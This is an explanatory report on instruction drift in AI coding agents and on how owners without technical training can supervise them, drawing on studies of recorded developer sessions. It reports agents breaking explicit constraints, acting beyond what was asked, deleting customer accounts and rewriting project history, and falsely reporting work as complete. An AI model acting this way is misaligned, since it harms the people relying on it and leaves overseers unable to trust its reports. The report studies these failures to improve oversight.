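# Instruction drift in AI coding agents and how owners without technical training supervise them

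## What is delegated, to whom, and what counts as drift

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits software files, runs commands and uses the results to continue working until it judges the task finished. A user can start it with a paragraph of ordinary English. Programmers were the first to use such agents, and most of what researchers know about the agents comes from studying programmers. Small firms now use them too, including some where nobody can program. A non-expert owner is someone who runs such a firm, commissions software from an agent and cannot judge the code by reading it.

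Agents sometimes fail to follow an instruction from the start. In other cases they follow it at first but less reliably as the work goes on, which is called instruction drift. A non-expert owner has to notice this drift in a product whose workings they cannot see.

An invented firm makes the problem concrete. Ten people hire out cement mixers, ladders and small diggers, and they keep their bookings in a spreadsheet. The owner asks an agent for a booking app and adds five rules:

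- Prices include tax.
- The app must never book one item twice for the same dates.
- Only the manager may issue refunds.
- The agent must not change live customer records, meaning the data that staff and customers are using now, as opposed to a test copy.
- The agent must ask before it adds a paid service.

### From request to reply

The owner's message is a small part of what the model gets. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the booking app they would run roughly like this:

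1. A program that surrounds the model puts together one long text, the prompt. It holds OpenAI's own instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the owner's standing rules if there are any, and at the end the owner's message. Standing rules are instructions in a file or on a settings page that the agent gets in every session.
2. The model takes in the prompt and outputs either a reply to the owner or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder.
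3. If the output is a tool request, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model gets the longer prompt and produces its next output. It might open the spreadsheet, write a file for the calendar, start the app, run into an error and edit the file again.
5. When an output contains a message and no tool request, the loop stops and the owner can type again.

Each item in the prompt has a rank, which sets how much weight the model should give it. In Codex, the owner's standing rules normally have the same rank as the owner's chat messages, and both rank below OpenAI's instructions.

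The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, likewise says that Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and verifying can include running tests. But the model also chooses what to test, and nothing in the basic loop forces it to try booking the same mixer twice. The closing message ("the booking calendar is ready and working") is a self-report, the agent's own statement of what it did and whether it worked.

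A coding agent can take many steps to carry out a single request. In a worked example from Anthropic's *Agent loop*, an agent asked to fix failing tests takes four passes. It runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, then reports success. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds before it replies. The owner of the hire firm typed one paragraph and may have delegated several hundred small choices, most of which the owner and the agent will never discuss.

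(The two companies count differently. Anthropic's *Agent loop* calls each pass a turn. OpenAI uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the reply, which is the more natural sense for someone sitting at the keyboard. A session is one continuous exchange made up of such turns.)

### What the model has in front of it

The model has access to the earlier conversation only because the program sends it again. Bolin explains that the prompt for each new message includes the earlier messages and tool calls, so it keeps getting longer. Each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at one time, and its own output counts towards that limit.

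The conversation shares that space with file contents and command results, and reading one big file can use thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The hire firm's five rules come to about fifty words. By the afternoon, they are a few lines near the top of a very long document that is mostly code and error messages.

When the window is nearly full, the program makes room by replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the session. A summary of the hire firm's session could easily keep "booking app with calendar and refunds" and drop the line about asking before adding a paid service. Codex also compacts automatically, and its summary includes an encrypted item that is meant to preserve the model's understanding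 of what came before but that the user cannot read.

Standing rules exist partly to get around this. Claude Code keeps them in a file called CLAUDE.md and sends the file's content again with every request, so the rules are not lost in compaction. They also carry over to new sessions, which otherwise start without the history of earlier ones. The agent may still fail to follow a rule that is in its context window.

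### App-building websites and command-line agents

An owner is likely to use a coding agent in one of two places. On an app-building website such as Replit or Lovable, the owner describes the product in a browser and the site builds it. Replit says that its agent writes the code, sets up the infrastructure and tests the result, and that the owner then refines the project by chat and publishes it. A command-line agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI runs on the owner's computer in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Claude Code can run any command there that the owner could.

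The loop is much the same in both, but they differ in how much the agent can access. The fourth rule, about customer records, illustrates the difference. Replit's *Production databases* explains that the agent works on a development database while the published app uses another, so later development does not directly modify live data. An agent on the owner's computer has no such separation unless somebody has set one up. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the owner can quickly undo a spoiled page layout. Rewinding does not restore databases or other remote systems, so an overwritten customer record may be gone unless the firm has a backup.

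App builders have their own version of standing rules, which Lovable calls workspace knowledge and project knowledge. Lovable also bills differently, charging both building an app and running its backend to one balance of credits. The two kinds of product overlap, since Anthropic lists a plugin through which Claude operates Lovable. The plugin asks for confirmation before it spends build credits, publishes to a public address or runs a database command that writes data. That would help the hire firm with Lovable's own charges, but the owner's fifth rule would still have to cover a text-message service with a separate monthly fee.

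### Four kinds of instruction

The hire firm's paragraph mixes instructions that behave differently. A University of Maryland course teaches students to include a goal, context, constraints and a means of verification in each request. This is sensible advice, but "constraints" is too broad a category for supervision.

**The goal** is what the owner wants to have at the end: a booking app for hire equipment.

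**Constraints on the result** limit what the finished app may do, and include the rules on tax, double booking and refunds. If the agent breaks one of these rules, the fault is in the app itself, where someone can in principle find it even long afterward.

**Constraints on the process** limit how the agent works, and include the rules on customer records and paid services. An agent can break both rules and still produce a flawless app, so trying out the app would not reveal the violations. The evidence would be in the session record, the database or a credit-card statement. The customer-records rule is also less clear than its owner probably thinks, because the finished app will have to save new customers' details to take bookings. The rule is meant to restrain the agent while it builds the app, and it would help if the owner said so.

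**Later corrections** arrive after the agent has built something. Suppose the first version charges a hire from Friday evening to Monday morning as three days, and the owner replies that a weekend counts as one. The agent then has to replace an assumption that may already be in the price calculator, the invoices and the refund screen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this difficulty to early commitment, drawing on simulated chats in which models made assumptions early and often failed to recover when later messages supplied the missing information. Those models were not using tools or editing files, so the chats show how the failure can arise but not how common it is in coding work.

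Corrections are normal and do not mean the owner wrote a bad request. Professional developers rarely give a complete specification at the start either. They refine it turn by turn as they see what the agent produces.

### Departures and drift

A departure is any action or result that conflicts with what the user asked for or forbade, whatever the cause. If the app books one digger to two builders at the same time, that is a departure whether the agent misread the rule against it, lost the rule in compaction or wrote faulty code.

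*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such conflicts, uses a slightly different definition. It examined logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, considering both what developers explicitly asked for and what they actually wanted. Its categories include breaking an explicit constraint, going beyond the stated scope, and plausible misreadings, as when a developer asked for pagination and got a page that scrolls endlessly instead of numbered pages. Such misreadings are borderline cases of drift. If the request really did leave the matter open, the owner has found a gap in the request and can fill it in the next message.

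Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only when the developer objected to it in the conversation. This is a reasonable way to study logs, but it misses every departure that nobody noticed, and a non-expert owner will probably notice fewer than a developer would.

Drift means that departures become more likely, or pile up, as work goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They give the example of a coding agent that at first edits only the files it may touch, then gradually moves into forbidden folders. Their experiments used a simulated stock-trading job and models that are now old, but their measure of drift is still useful. They ran the agent once under pressure to abandon its goal and once without pressure, then compared the two runs. If an agent put 80% of its budget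 into suitable investments without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They separately scored drift through inaction, such as keeping investments that the agent should have sold.

Comparing an agent's behavior with a baseline distinguishes drift from other departures from instructions. If an agent leaves out tax in its first version, it has departed from its instructions, but that alone is no evidence of drift. If it asks before adding a paid map service in the morning, then adds a paid text-message service in the afternoon without asking, it is at least showing the pattern of drift, though two events prove little. Errors can also accumulate without drift, as when one wrong assumption about weekend prices spreads to invoices, receipts and refunds while the agent's attention to its instructions stays the same.

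Drift also does not have to keep getting worse. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models moved from a user's original instructions over simulated conversations and found that the distance levelled off. The simulations did not involve coding work, but the finding is still a good reason not to define drift as something that always worsens.

Instruction drift differs from "model drift", a term statisticians and IT departments already use. IT Brew's *How today's vibe coders fight model drift* includes a definition from Stanford's Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence institute, which applies the term to a model that performs worse over time because real-world data have changed since its training. This can happen when a model trained on metric measurements is given imperial ones. Instruction drift can happen in one afternoon, with the same model and the same kind of data. IT Brew also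 applies "model drift" to business apps, including a roofing company's customer database, whose builder checks after every change whether a button has disappeared. A button that disappears during an unrelated change is a departure in the sense used for coding agents, and it can happen without any new data.

### Vibe coding, by choice and by necessity

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a social-media post in February 2025. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, date the post to 2 February, while Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, dates it to 6 February. Karpathy described a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists", accept every change without reading it and paste error messages back to the AI without comment.

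The term "vibe coding" soon spread to almost any programming with AI. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 sources, therefore uses two definitions. The minimum one requires only that a person states what is wanted in natural language and that a model writes and revises the code. The stricter one adds that the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects the output mainly by how it behaves. The stricter definition fits the owner of the hire firm. *What is agentic engineering?* (Gutowska, 2026) reports that Karpathy later proposed the term "agentic engineering" for work that people with engineering expertise oversee.

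Karpathy could have read the code but chose not to, and that choice has become common among professionals. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits with some discomfort that he no longer reviews every line that agents write for him, even in software for serious use. He compares this to relying on another team's work, where he reads the code only when something goes wrong. He describes a non-programmer as telling the agent that the thing does not work and hoping for the best. This is reprompting, which means describing an error and asking the agent to try again without diagnosing the cause.

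Research has paid much more attention to people who can inspect code than to owners without technical training. Sarkar and Drosos analysed recorded vibe-coding sessions and concluded that the practice shifts programming expertise to other tasks, such as judging code quickly and knowing when to take over by hand. They had wanted to compare programmers with non-programmers but dropped the comparison because everyone in their recordings had programming expertise.

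Both kinds of user can open the hire firm's app, look at a price and try to book the same mixer twice. If an ordinary employee logs in and finds no refund button, it looks to the owner as if the third rule holds. A developer can also read the code, and may find that the agent hid the button but left the refund command open to any employee who knows how to send it.

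## What departures look like in recorded work sessions

A developer who finds such an open refund command will usually complain to the agent, sometimes with swearing, and the complaint stays in the session log. Some developers let a tool save these logs next to their published code, and researchers have used them to study departures in ordinary work rather than in tests.

Tang and colleagues drew their 20,574 sessions from two such sources. SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with an agent as files inside the project, supplied 14,789 of them. On 30 April 2026, the researchers collected all the SpecStory files they could find on GitHub, a site where many programmers publish code, going back to September 2024. The other 5,785 come from a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) present in *SWE-chat*. The developers who produced those sessions had installed a logging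 tool called Entire and agreed to make their logs public. Together the two sources cover 1,639 repositories, project folders that keep a history of every saved change.

Unlike the hire firm, these users mostly write and publish software, and they took up new tools early. Where the logs name the agent, it works inside a code editor, like Cursor or GitHub Copilot, or on the command line, like Claude Code or Codex. None is an app-building website.

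### From complaint to episode

GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, analyzed the sessions in three passes. It first read each session as a whole and listed every breakdown it could tie to quotations, which gave 29,896 candidates. It then removed candidates whose quotations did not support the claim, leaving 16,118. Finally, it labelled each remaining breakdown by what went wrong, why, its consequences and how it ended. Each breakdown counts as one episode, however many messages the developer wrote complaining about it.

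To check the model's work, two experts reviewed a sample of 200 surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine, so about 1,100 of the 16,118 are probably false alarms. They also checked 30 sessions for anything the model had missed, and rated it 1.77 out of 2.

To check the labels, two researchers sorted 100 episodes by hand and settled their disagreements. The model's labels matched theirs 82% of the time on average. The model did well at telling whether an episode had visibly ended (96%) and fairly well at naming what went wrong (84%). It did worse on causes (72%) and severity of damage (64%), where the two researchers also often disagreed with each other. The team also ran 500 sessions through Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, which found 362 episodes where GPT-5.4 had found 340, with a similar mix.

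### Seven forms

About 30% of episodes are labeled with more than one of the seven forms, so the shares below add up to about 130%, and adding any two could count some episodes twice. Each share is a percentage of episodes, so the first row does not mean that agents broke a constraint in 38% of sessions.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
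| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | The developer wanted a minimal change so that one database column could be empty. The agent set up a full migration procedure. |
| Misread what the user wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | The endless-scrolling page that a developer got after asking for pagination. |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | The agent declared ten out of ten tasks complete. The developer tried the feature and hit a database error. |
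| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | The agent added a test that expected the year 1961 where the program returned 1936. |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | The agent blamed old settings at a hosting service for errors in the developer's own files. |
| Did more than the user asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | The developer asked why slide 2 was in landscape. The agent changed the format of the document. |
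| Botched a command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's terminal did not accept. |

The constraints in the top row cover both the code and the process, in the sense used for the hire firm. Agents asked for confirmation after a developer had told them not to, and ticked off tasks that they were supposed to leave open until the developer approved them. Some agents kept doing this after repeated complaints.

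The slide example shows a common type of departure, in which the developer asks a question and the agent treats it as an order. The agent guessed that the landscape format was the problem and switched the document to a squarer one, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Similarly, if an owner asks why a weekend hire is charged as three days, the agent may rewrite the price calculator instead of answering.

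Users have the most influence over misread intent. In 44% of those episodes, the developer's request left a gap and the agent filled it with something plausible. When an agent broke a constraint, however, the developer had usually spelled out the instruction.

The logs give little evidence of why agents break constraints. Tang and colleagues label 74% of these episodes "instruction-following failure", which means the agent had a clear instruction, did not follow it, and left no hint of a more specific reason. Across all episodes, that label and "cannot determine" together account for 63%. Losing track of something settled earlier in the conversation accounts for only 4.30%, although the two vaguer labels could include many unrecognised cases of it.

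Some forms of departure tend to occur in the same session. Faulty code and inaccurate reports appear together about 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, and misread intent and overreach about 1.4 times as often. Broken constraints and faulty code appear together only about 0.7 times as often as expected by chance. This may be partly because the data combine command-line sessions, where broken constraints are concentrated, with editor sessions, where faulty code is concentrated. Even so, the pattern gives an owner no reason to think the agent left the customer records alone just because the app runs well.

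The 20,574 sessions contained 16,118 episodes, or about 0.8 per session, but the episodes cluster. An episode occurred in 51.9% of sessions when the previous session in the same repository had one, and in 33.6% when it did not. If the overall share of sessions with an episode stays level from one session to the next, these rates imply that around four sessions in ten contained at least one. The clustering is not in itself evidence of drift, because it could have other explanations, such as a difficult project or a developer who complains a lot.

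### What departures cost, and who put them right

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer spent extra effort or lost trust in the agent, but the project was not harmed. The developer read incorrect output, corrected it, or stopped believing the agent's next message. Another 8.44% of episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse. Most of that damage was to the code being worked on, such as a program that no longer started, but some extended beyond it, as when an agent published the wrong page to a live website.

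Eleven episodes, 0.07% of the total, caused damage that was hard to reverse, five of them to systems outside the project. In the worst one described in detail, a developer wanted to let customers log in without a password. The agent changed the configuration of the service that held the customer accounts, which made the service delete the accounts and start afresh. The developer angrily said that existing user data was gone, then found that the agent's next change would have deleted the accounts again. In another case, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

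The figure of 11 is uncertain because the model and the experts agreed less on severity than on any other label. In the 500-session rerun, hard-to-reverse damage made up less than 2% of episodes whichever model labelled them. That supports calling it rare, but 2% of the 16,118 episodes would be about 320, far more than 11.

The harm also stayed low because developers saw most of these mistakes within a message or two and objected before the mistakes could spread. Tang and colleagues make the same point and warn against reading the 90.50% as evidence that the agents are safe in themselves. If nobody at the hire firm notices that the app leaves tax out of its weekend prices, the harm grows from "effort" to a month of wrong invoices.

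A resolution was visible in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%), but this doesn't measure how often problems were fixed, because people tell an agent when something is broken and rarely come back to confirm that it now works. In 91.49% of those 1,504 episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back. Developers said they had taken over the work themselves in 5.52%, and agents corrected themselves unprompted in 2.99%, or about 45 cases.

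That last figure almost certainly understates how often agents catch their own errors. An episode requires an objection from the developer, so the figure normally leaves out cases where an agent breaks something, sees the error message and repairs it before anyone comments. It does show that once a mistake reached the developer, the developer nearly always started the repair. A professional can often do this by naming the file and the fault. A non-expert owner may be able to get a wrong price fixed just by saying it is wrong, but cannot object to a fault that has no visible symptom.

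### Editors and command lines

About 12,200 of the sessions took place in editors, where the agent runs in a panel beside the code and the developer can watch each change appear. About 8,300 were on the command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs. Developers typically sent three messages in an editor session and five in a command-line session.

Editors had roughly one departure episode for every eight messages, compared with one for every twenty on the command line. This does not make the command line safer, because a single message there may start far more work. As the table shows, broken constraints made up half of the command-line episodes and a third of those in editors, while faulty code was nearly three times as common in editors.

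When command-line agents caused damage, it reached further than damage in editors. It affected the wider project, such as other files or the project's history, in 31% of command-line damage cases and 13% of those in editors. Systems outside the project were involved in 8% of command-line damage cases and under 2% of those in editors. A command-line agent can publish a site, change cloud services and rewrite a project's history, so its mistakes can affect those too.

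The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool, because the two groups used different agents for different tasks and the command-line sessions are more recent. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the SpecStory logs, the differences ran in the same direction, though some were smaller. Owners who use an app builder fall outside both groups. They watch the result appear in a browser, a little like editor users, but they delegate in large chunks and leave the publishing to the website, which is closer to how command-line users work.

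### Fewer departures per message, and a changing mix

Episodes per user message became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted line falls by 0.000264 a day, or about twelve episodes per hundred messages over fifteen months. That is a large drop, given that editor sessions averaged about thirteen per hundred over the whole dataset. Better models could explain it. So could the concentration of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, in the later months.

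Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. A category's share can grow even when the number of episodes in it falls. Suppose a hundred messages used to produce 20 episodes, including 6 broken constraints, and now produce 10, including 4. Broken constraints have risen from 30% to 40% of episodes, but the owner sees fewer of them.

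The trend for constraints is better supported than the one for self-reports because it holds separately in editors and on the command line. The share for self-reports also rises in both settings, but neither rise is distinguishable from chance on its own. Tang and colleagues suggest that model developers can easily reward code that passes its tests, but have a harder time measuring whether an agent respected a user's wishes or described its work honestly. The logs are consistent with this explanation but can't be used to test it.

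If the pattern continues, agents will make fewer mistakes that crash an app, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be broken rules and unfounded claims of success. This is a mixed improvement for non-expert owners, because a crash is the one kind of failure they can recognise without training.

### Objections and discarded code

The September 2026 release of *SWE-chat* holds almost 18,000 sessions. An earlier, smaller version supplied about seven in ten of the command-line sessions that Tang's team used, so the collection is not an independent check on their results, but Baumann and colleagues measured different things.

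Users pushed back on what the agent had just done in 45.7% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it did not work. They interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns. The agents seldom stopped to check with the user. In the first release, from April 2026, Claude Code paused to ask a question in 1.4% of turns. One user asked for a change to a project's introductory text file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word.

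The figures for pushback (nearly half of all turns) and episodes (one for every twenty command-line messages) differ partly because they count different things. A user can send four irritated messages about one broken rule, which count as one episode and four instances of pushback. The pushback label also covers users who changed their minds halfway, where the agent had done nothing wrong. The classifier was a small model, chosen partly for its price, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback at all. Users probably notice departures at a rate somewhere between the two figures.

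Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code developers kept. They replayed every edit an agent made, tagged each line by who had written it, and compared the result with the version the developer saved to the project's history. In the September release, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived, up from 44.3% in April. The agents may have improved, but the group of users also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Discarded code is also only a rough measure of failure, because people throw away code they were just trying out.

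In the April figures, the researchers separated out sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. They call this vibe coding, although the measure doesn't cover whether anyone read the code. In those sessions 59% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 38% where human and agent wrote the code together. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the agent did better work in those sessions or the users looked less closely.

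Another language model rated each session's overall success from 0 to 100, and despite all this friction, 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. The users in these logs therefore made real progress with their agents most of the time, and a session with two or three departures can still end in working software. But under the scoring guide, a score of 50 to 69 means that a significant part of the job is unfinished or the solution has a known defect.

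The guide also tells the model to treat a satisfied user as a sign of success and to give heavy weight to how the session ended. A user's thanks for a booking app therefore raise the score, even if the app will double-book next month. Two human raters scoring the same sessions also agreed only moderately.

### Departures that nobody complained about

Both studies depend on a person noticing something. Tang and colleagues count a departure only when the developer objects, which keeps them from substituting their own opinions for the developer's, but they can miss departures in several ways.

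A departure may come in the agent's last reply. No user message follows that reply, so nothing in the session can show that it was wrong. The median Codex session had one user message, so at least half of the Codex sessions had no later message in which the user could object. An owner who types a paragraph, gets an app and publishes it leaves this kind of log.

Users may also correct a departure by hand. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose users also edit the code, reports changes to the project attributed to the user in 59.0% of the sessions it analyzed from the April logs. Many of those changes were probably ordinary work, but a developer who sees a wrong number and types the right one has corrected a departure without telling anybody. Small coding faults are easier to fix this way than broken rules are, which may partly explain why broken rules top the table.

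The user may also give up. Entire publishes a log only when the developer saves some of the resulting code, so the collection leaves out sessions that users abandon without saving any. Baumann and colleagues expect this to inflate their figures for success and surviving code.

The last possibility, which matters most for a non-expert owner, is that the user never finds out. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) distinguishes visible failures, which the user reacts to, from invisible ones, which the user does not catch. A conversation can contain both. In the paper's example, a user corrects a factual error but does not see that the AI has also silently dropped a requirement. A conversation with an invisible failure may look like a success and even end with the user thanking the AI.

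The rejected candidates in Tang's study hint at how many departures could go unnoticed. Of the 13,778 candidates that the model rejected in its second pass, about 5,300 were rejected because the model had flagged a problem with the agent's work but the developer had not. Some of these were surely false alarms, in which the agent did something unrequested and the developer was happy with it. Others may have been departures that the developer missed, which look the same in the log.

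People also seem to complain more about problems they can see. Baumann and colleagues grouped user messages by topic, and two topics tied for the most pushback, at 74%. One was work on the visible part of an app, such as its buttons and page layouts. The other consisted mainly of messages from one repository, which belongs to the makers of the logging tool. The complaints about visible work are partly a matter of taste, because people disagree about layouts, but a crooked button is also much easier to notice than a missing permission check.

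For the April release, the researchers ran an automatic security scanner on the project before and after each saved change, so this measurement did not rely on anyone noticing a problem. Changes that the agent wrote almost entirely, and that a developer then accepted and saved, introduced 0.76 suspected weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.08 for changes that people wrote alone. The comparison is rough because the agent-written changes also removed more weaknesses and the tasks may have differed.

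Applying the developers' rates to small firms would therefore be a mistake. An owner who cannot edit code has to type every complaint into the chat, so the log would capture more of what that owner notices, but the owner notices less than a developer would. If two builders turn up for the same digger, the owner will tell the agent, perhaps weeks later and in a new session. If any employee can trigger a refund with the right command but nobody has tried yet, the owner won't know to complain, and a researcher reading the log would count no departure.

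## How instructions lose force as the work gets longer

Suppose the owner of the hire firm says at nine in the morning that only the manager may issue refunds, and at four in the afternoon the agent puts a refund button on every employee's screen. The length of the day could have contributed in four ways:

- The rule is still in the context window, but among so much code and command output that the model gives it little weight.
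- The owner explained refunds in several messages, and the agent never combined them into one consistent design.
- Compaction dropped the rule or changed its wording.
- The agent made a mistake at ten o'clock, such as giving every employee the same kind of account, and built the rest of the app on it.

Experiments most directly support the second explanation. Researchers have also watched agents build on their own mistakes, though it is hard to tell how many later failures this causes. The other two explanations are mostly inferences from experiments that measured something else. All of this work used programming tasks, with developers or scripts as the users, so none of it covers non-expert owners.

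### A rule among files and error messages

In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents build a small server and then change it up to 100 times. A server here is the part of an app that stores records and answers requests from the app's screens. The hire firm's app would need one to hold its items, customers and bookings.

A program starts each scenario with a design for two or three kinds of record. At every turn, a language model or a random sampler picks about five changes from a fixed menu, such as adding a field or renaming a record type. The program rejects changes that don't fit the current design and combines the accepted changes into one request. It then updates its own copy of the design and derives new tests from that copy, so no AI writes the tests. The agent gets the request in plain English but cannot see the tests. A file of general instructions stays in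 the agent's folder throughout. In the strictest version, the scenario ends the first time the agent fails a turn.

The team tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Nemotron Super and two versions of Devstral. The best combination of model and surrounding program, GLM-5 in Mini-SWE, passed an average of 6.2 turns, including the first build. Most combinations passed fewer than two. The team left out commercial models because testing a single configuration would have cost about $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $22,700 with GPT-5.5. Newer models have since superseded both, as well as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

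A short run can happen without drift. If an agent has the same chance *p* of passing every turn, it will pass *p* / (1 − *p*) turns on average before its first failure, or about six when *p* is 86%. A steady failure rate of one turn in seven would therefore produce GLM-5's result without drift. The server also grows as changes accumulate, so later turns may be harder even for an agent that forgets nothing.

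In many of the failures, agents didn't follow written instructions. They often let a field stay empty when the instructions said it could not, which is like accepting a booking with no return date. The instructions also told agents to stop programs only by their exact process number, but some agents stopped every program with a matching name, including the one that was running them.

Sobal and colleagues think agents likely pay less attention to instructions as the context grows. They did not test this, for example by making the same request early and late in a session. The instructions remained in the folder, where the agent could have reread them, but a model that was careless from the start would leave the same record.

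*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, twice on 200 programming tasks. In the second run, a separate mechanism read each tool result and sometimes inserted a short reminder before the agent's next step, using only information already visible in the session. The agent made fewer errors of each of the four kinds they tracked, including editing code that the evidence gave no reason to touch. Some of the original errors therefore came from failing to use information the model already had. Because the experiment didn't vary the length of the context, it supports only half of the explanation, that a rule can be present and still have too little effect.

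Long sessions change how models talk. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at several points and asked the copies unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models answered at least 0.30 points less like a reserved assistant after a real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The change was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily. The test mainly measured manner. A model that says it loves Python may still follow a rule that only the manager can issue refunds, so the result doesn't show that models become less obedient as sessions get longer.

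### Requirements that arrive in pieces

*When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compared giving an agent a full specification at once with revealing it over a session. Claude Code and Codex each built the methods from 20 recent machine-learning papers under both conditions, for a total of 80 runs. In one condition, the agent got the whole paper in its first prompt. In the other, it never saw the paper but received about 60 requests that began vaguely and gradually revealed the same design. The researchers call the loss of faithfulness in the second condition SLUMP.

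Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic has since superseded, generated the synthetic requests by inventing a plausible research history for each paper and turning it into messages. The researchers do not name the model versions that did the building, but both companies have released newer models since the study, which dates from March 2026.

The researchers scored each finished project in two ways. For the first score, they broke the 20 designs into 371 components before any agent started. An AI judge then looked for each component in the code and scored it 0 (absent), 1 (wrong), 2 (simplified), 3 (equivalent) or 4 (faithful). On a sample of 120 components, the judge's score exactly matched one human rater's 92% of the time and the other's 87% of the time.

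The second score measures whether the final system uses the parts that the agent built along the way. It is the number of those parts (functions, for instance) that later code uses, divided by the number available. The overall score gives both equal weight:

overall faithfulness = ½ × (component score ÷ 4) + ½ × reuse score

| Agent and condition | Component score (0–4) | Reuse score (0–1) | Overall (0–1) |
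|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all at once | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Claude Code, in pieces | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Codex, all at once | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Codex, in pieces | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |

The full specification gave the better overall result on 16 of 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 of 20 with Codex. But Codex built the components just as faithfully either way, and nearly all of its loss was in the reuse score. That score is harder to interpret because the requests had the agents explore alternatives, and abandoned experiments leave behind parts that nobody should use. Those parts could lower the score even if the agent did nothing wrong, so the evidence for lost requirements is much stronger for Claude Code.

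An agent can meet a requirement and later lose it. In one 97-turn example, the user had specified piece by piece, by turn 40, that a model of large molecules should update three quantities at each step. The agent wrote a module that did this, but when it later assembled the final model, it bypassed the module and left out one of the updates. At the hire firm, this would be like writing a price calculator that counts a weekend as one day, then building an invoice screen that doesn't use the calculator.

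The pass rate of the agents' own tests had little to do with how faithfully the code followed the design, because an agent that has misunderstood the design can write tests for the misunderstood version.

The agent with the paper had less to infer, which may explain part of the gap. Nearly all the components (358 of 371) could be worked out from the conversation, but on average the requests stated only about two-thirds of them explicitly. The researchers also compared only finished projects, and say they did not measure drift within a session.

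A paper by Wu and colleagues addresses the first weakness by keeping the final requirements logically identical. *SpecPath and Specification-Path Sensitivity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, reports that a coding agent can write correct code from one clean prompt and broken code when the same requirement develops over three messages. This account is second-hand, but it fits the early-commitment explanation from the simulated chats. Those chats produced a widely quoted loss of 39%, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against applying to coding work.

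Yan and colleagues also tried a remedy, ProjectGuard, which keeps two records outside the conversation. One holds the design decisions that the user has made or accepted. The other is a list of the project's files and functions, taken directly from the code. Before each request, ProjectGuard uses both records and the earlier requests to write a short brief for the agent. If the context window is getting too full for the next job, it starts a new session and gives it the records.

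On Claude Code, this raised the component score from 2.718 to 3.000, closing 90% of the gap with the all-at-once score. The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181, and the number of absent or wrong ones fell from 72 to 49. But the score improved on only 13 papers, stayed the same on four and got worse on three, and the median paper recovered only about 35% of its gap. Codex had almost no component gap to recover, but reuse improved on 15 of the 19 papers where the researchers could compare it.

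### What compaction adds

Nobody disputes that compaction can lose an instruction. It is less clear how often an agent breaks a rule for this reason.

In an appendix, Yan and colleagues conclude that ProjectGuard helped Claude Code by making up for what compaction had lost. In their limitations section, they write more cautiously that the experiments do not isolate a single mechanism. The cautious claim is better supported, because the study did not compare runs that differed only in compaction. ProjectGuard might have helped just as much by putting scattered requirements next to each other.

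Ding and colleagues collected 57 sessions, 42 of which went through compaction at least once, for a total of 169 compactions. Compaction neither reliably restored the assistant's usual manner nor pushed it further away. This is little comfort to someone who depends on an instruction such as "ask before adding a paid service", because the summary it produces can easily drop that sentence while keeping the tone of the conversation.

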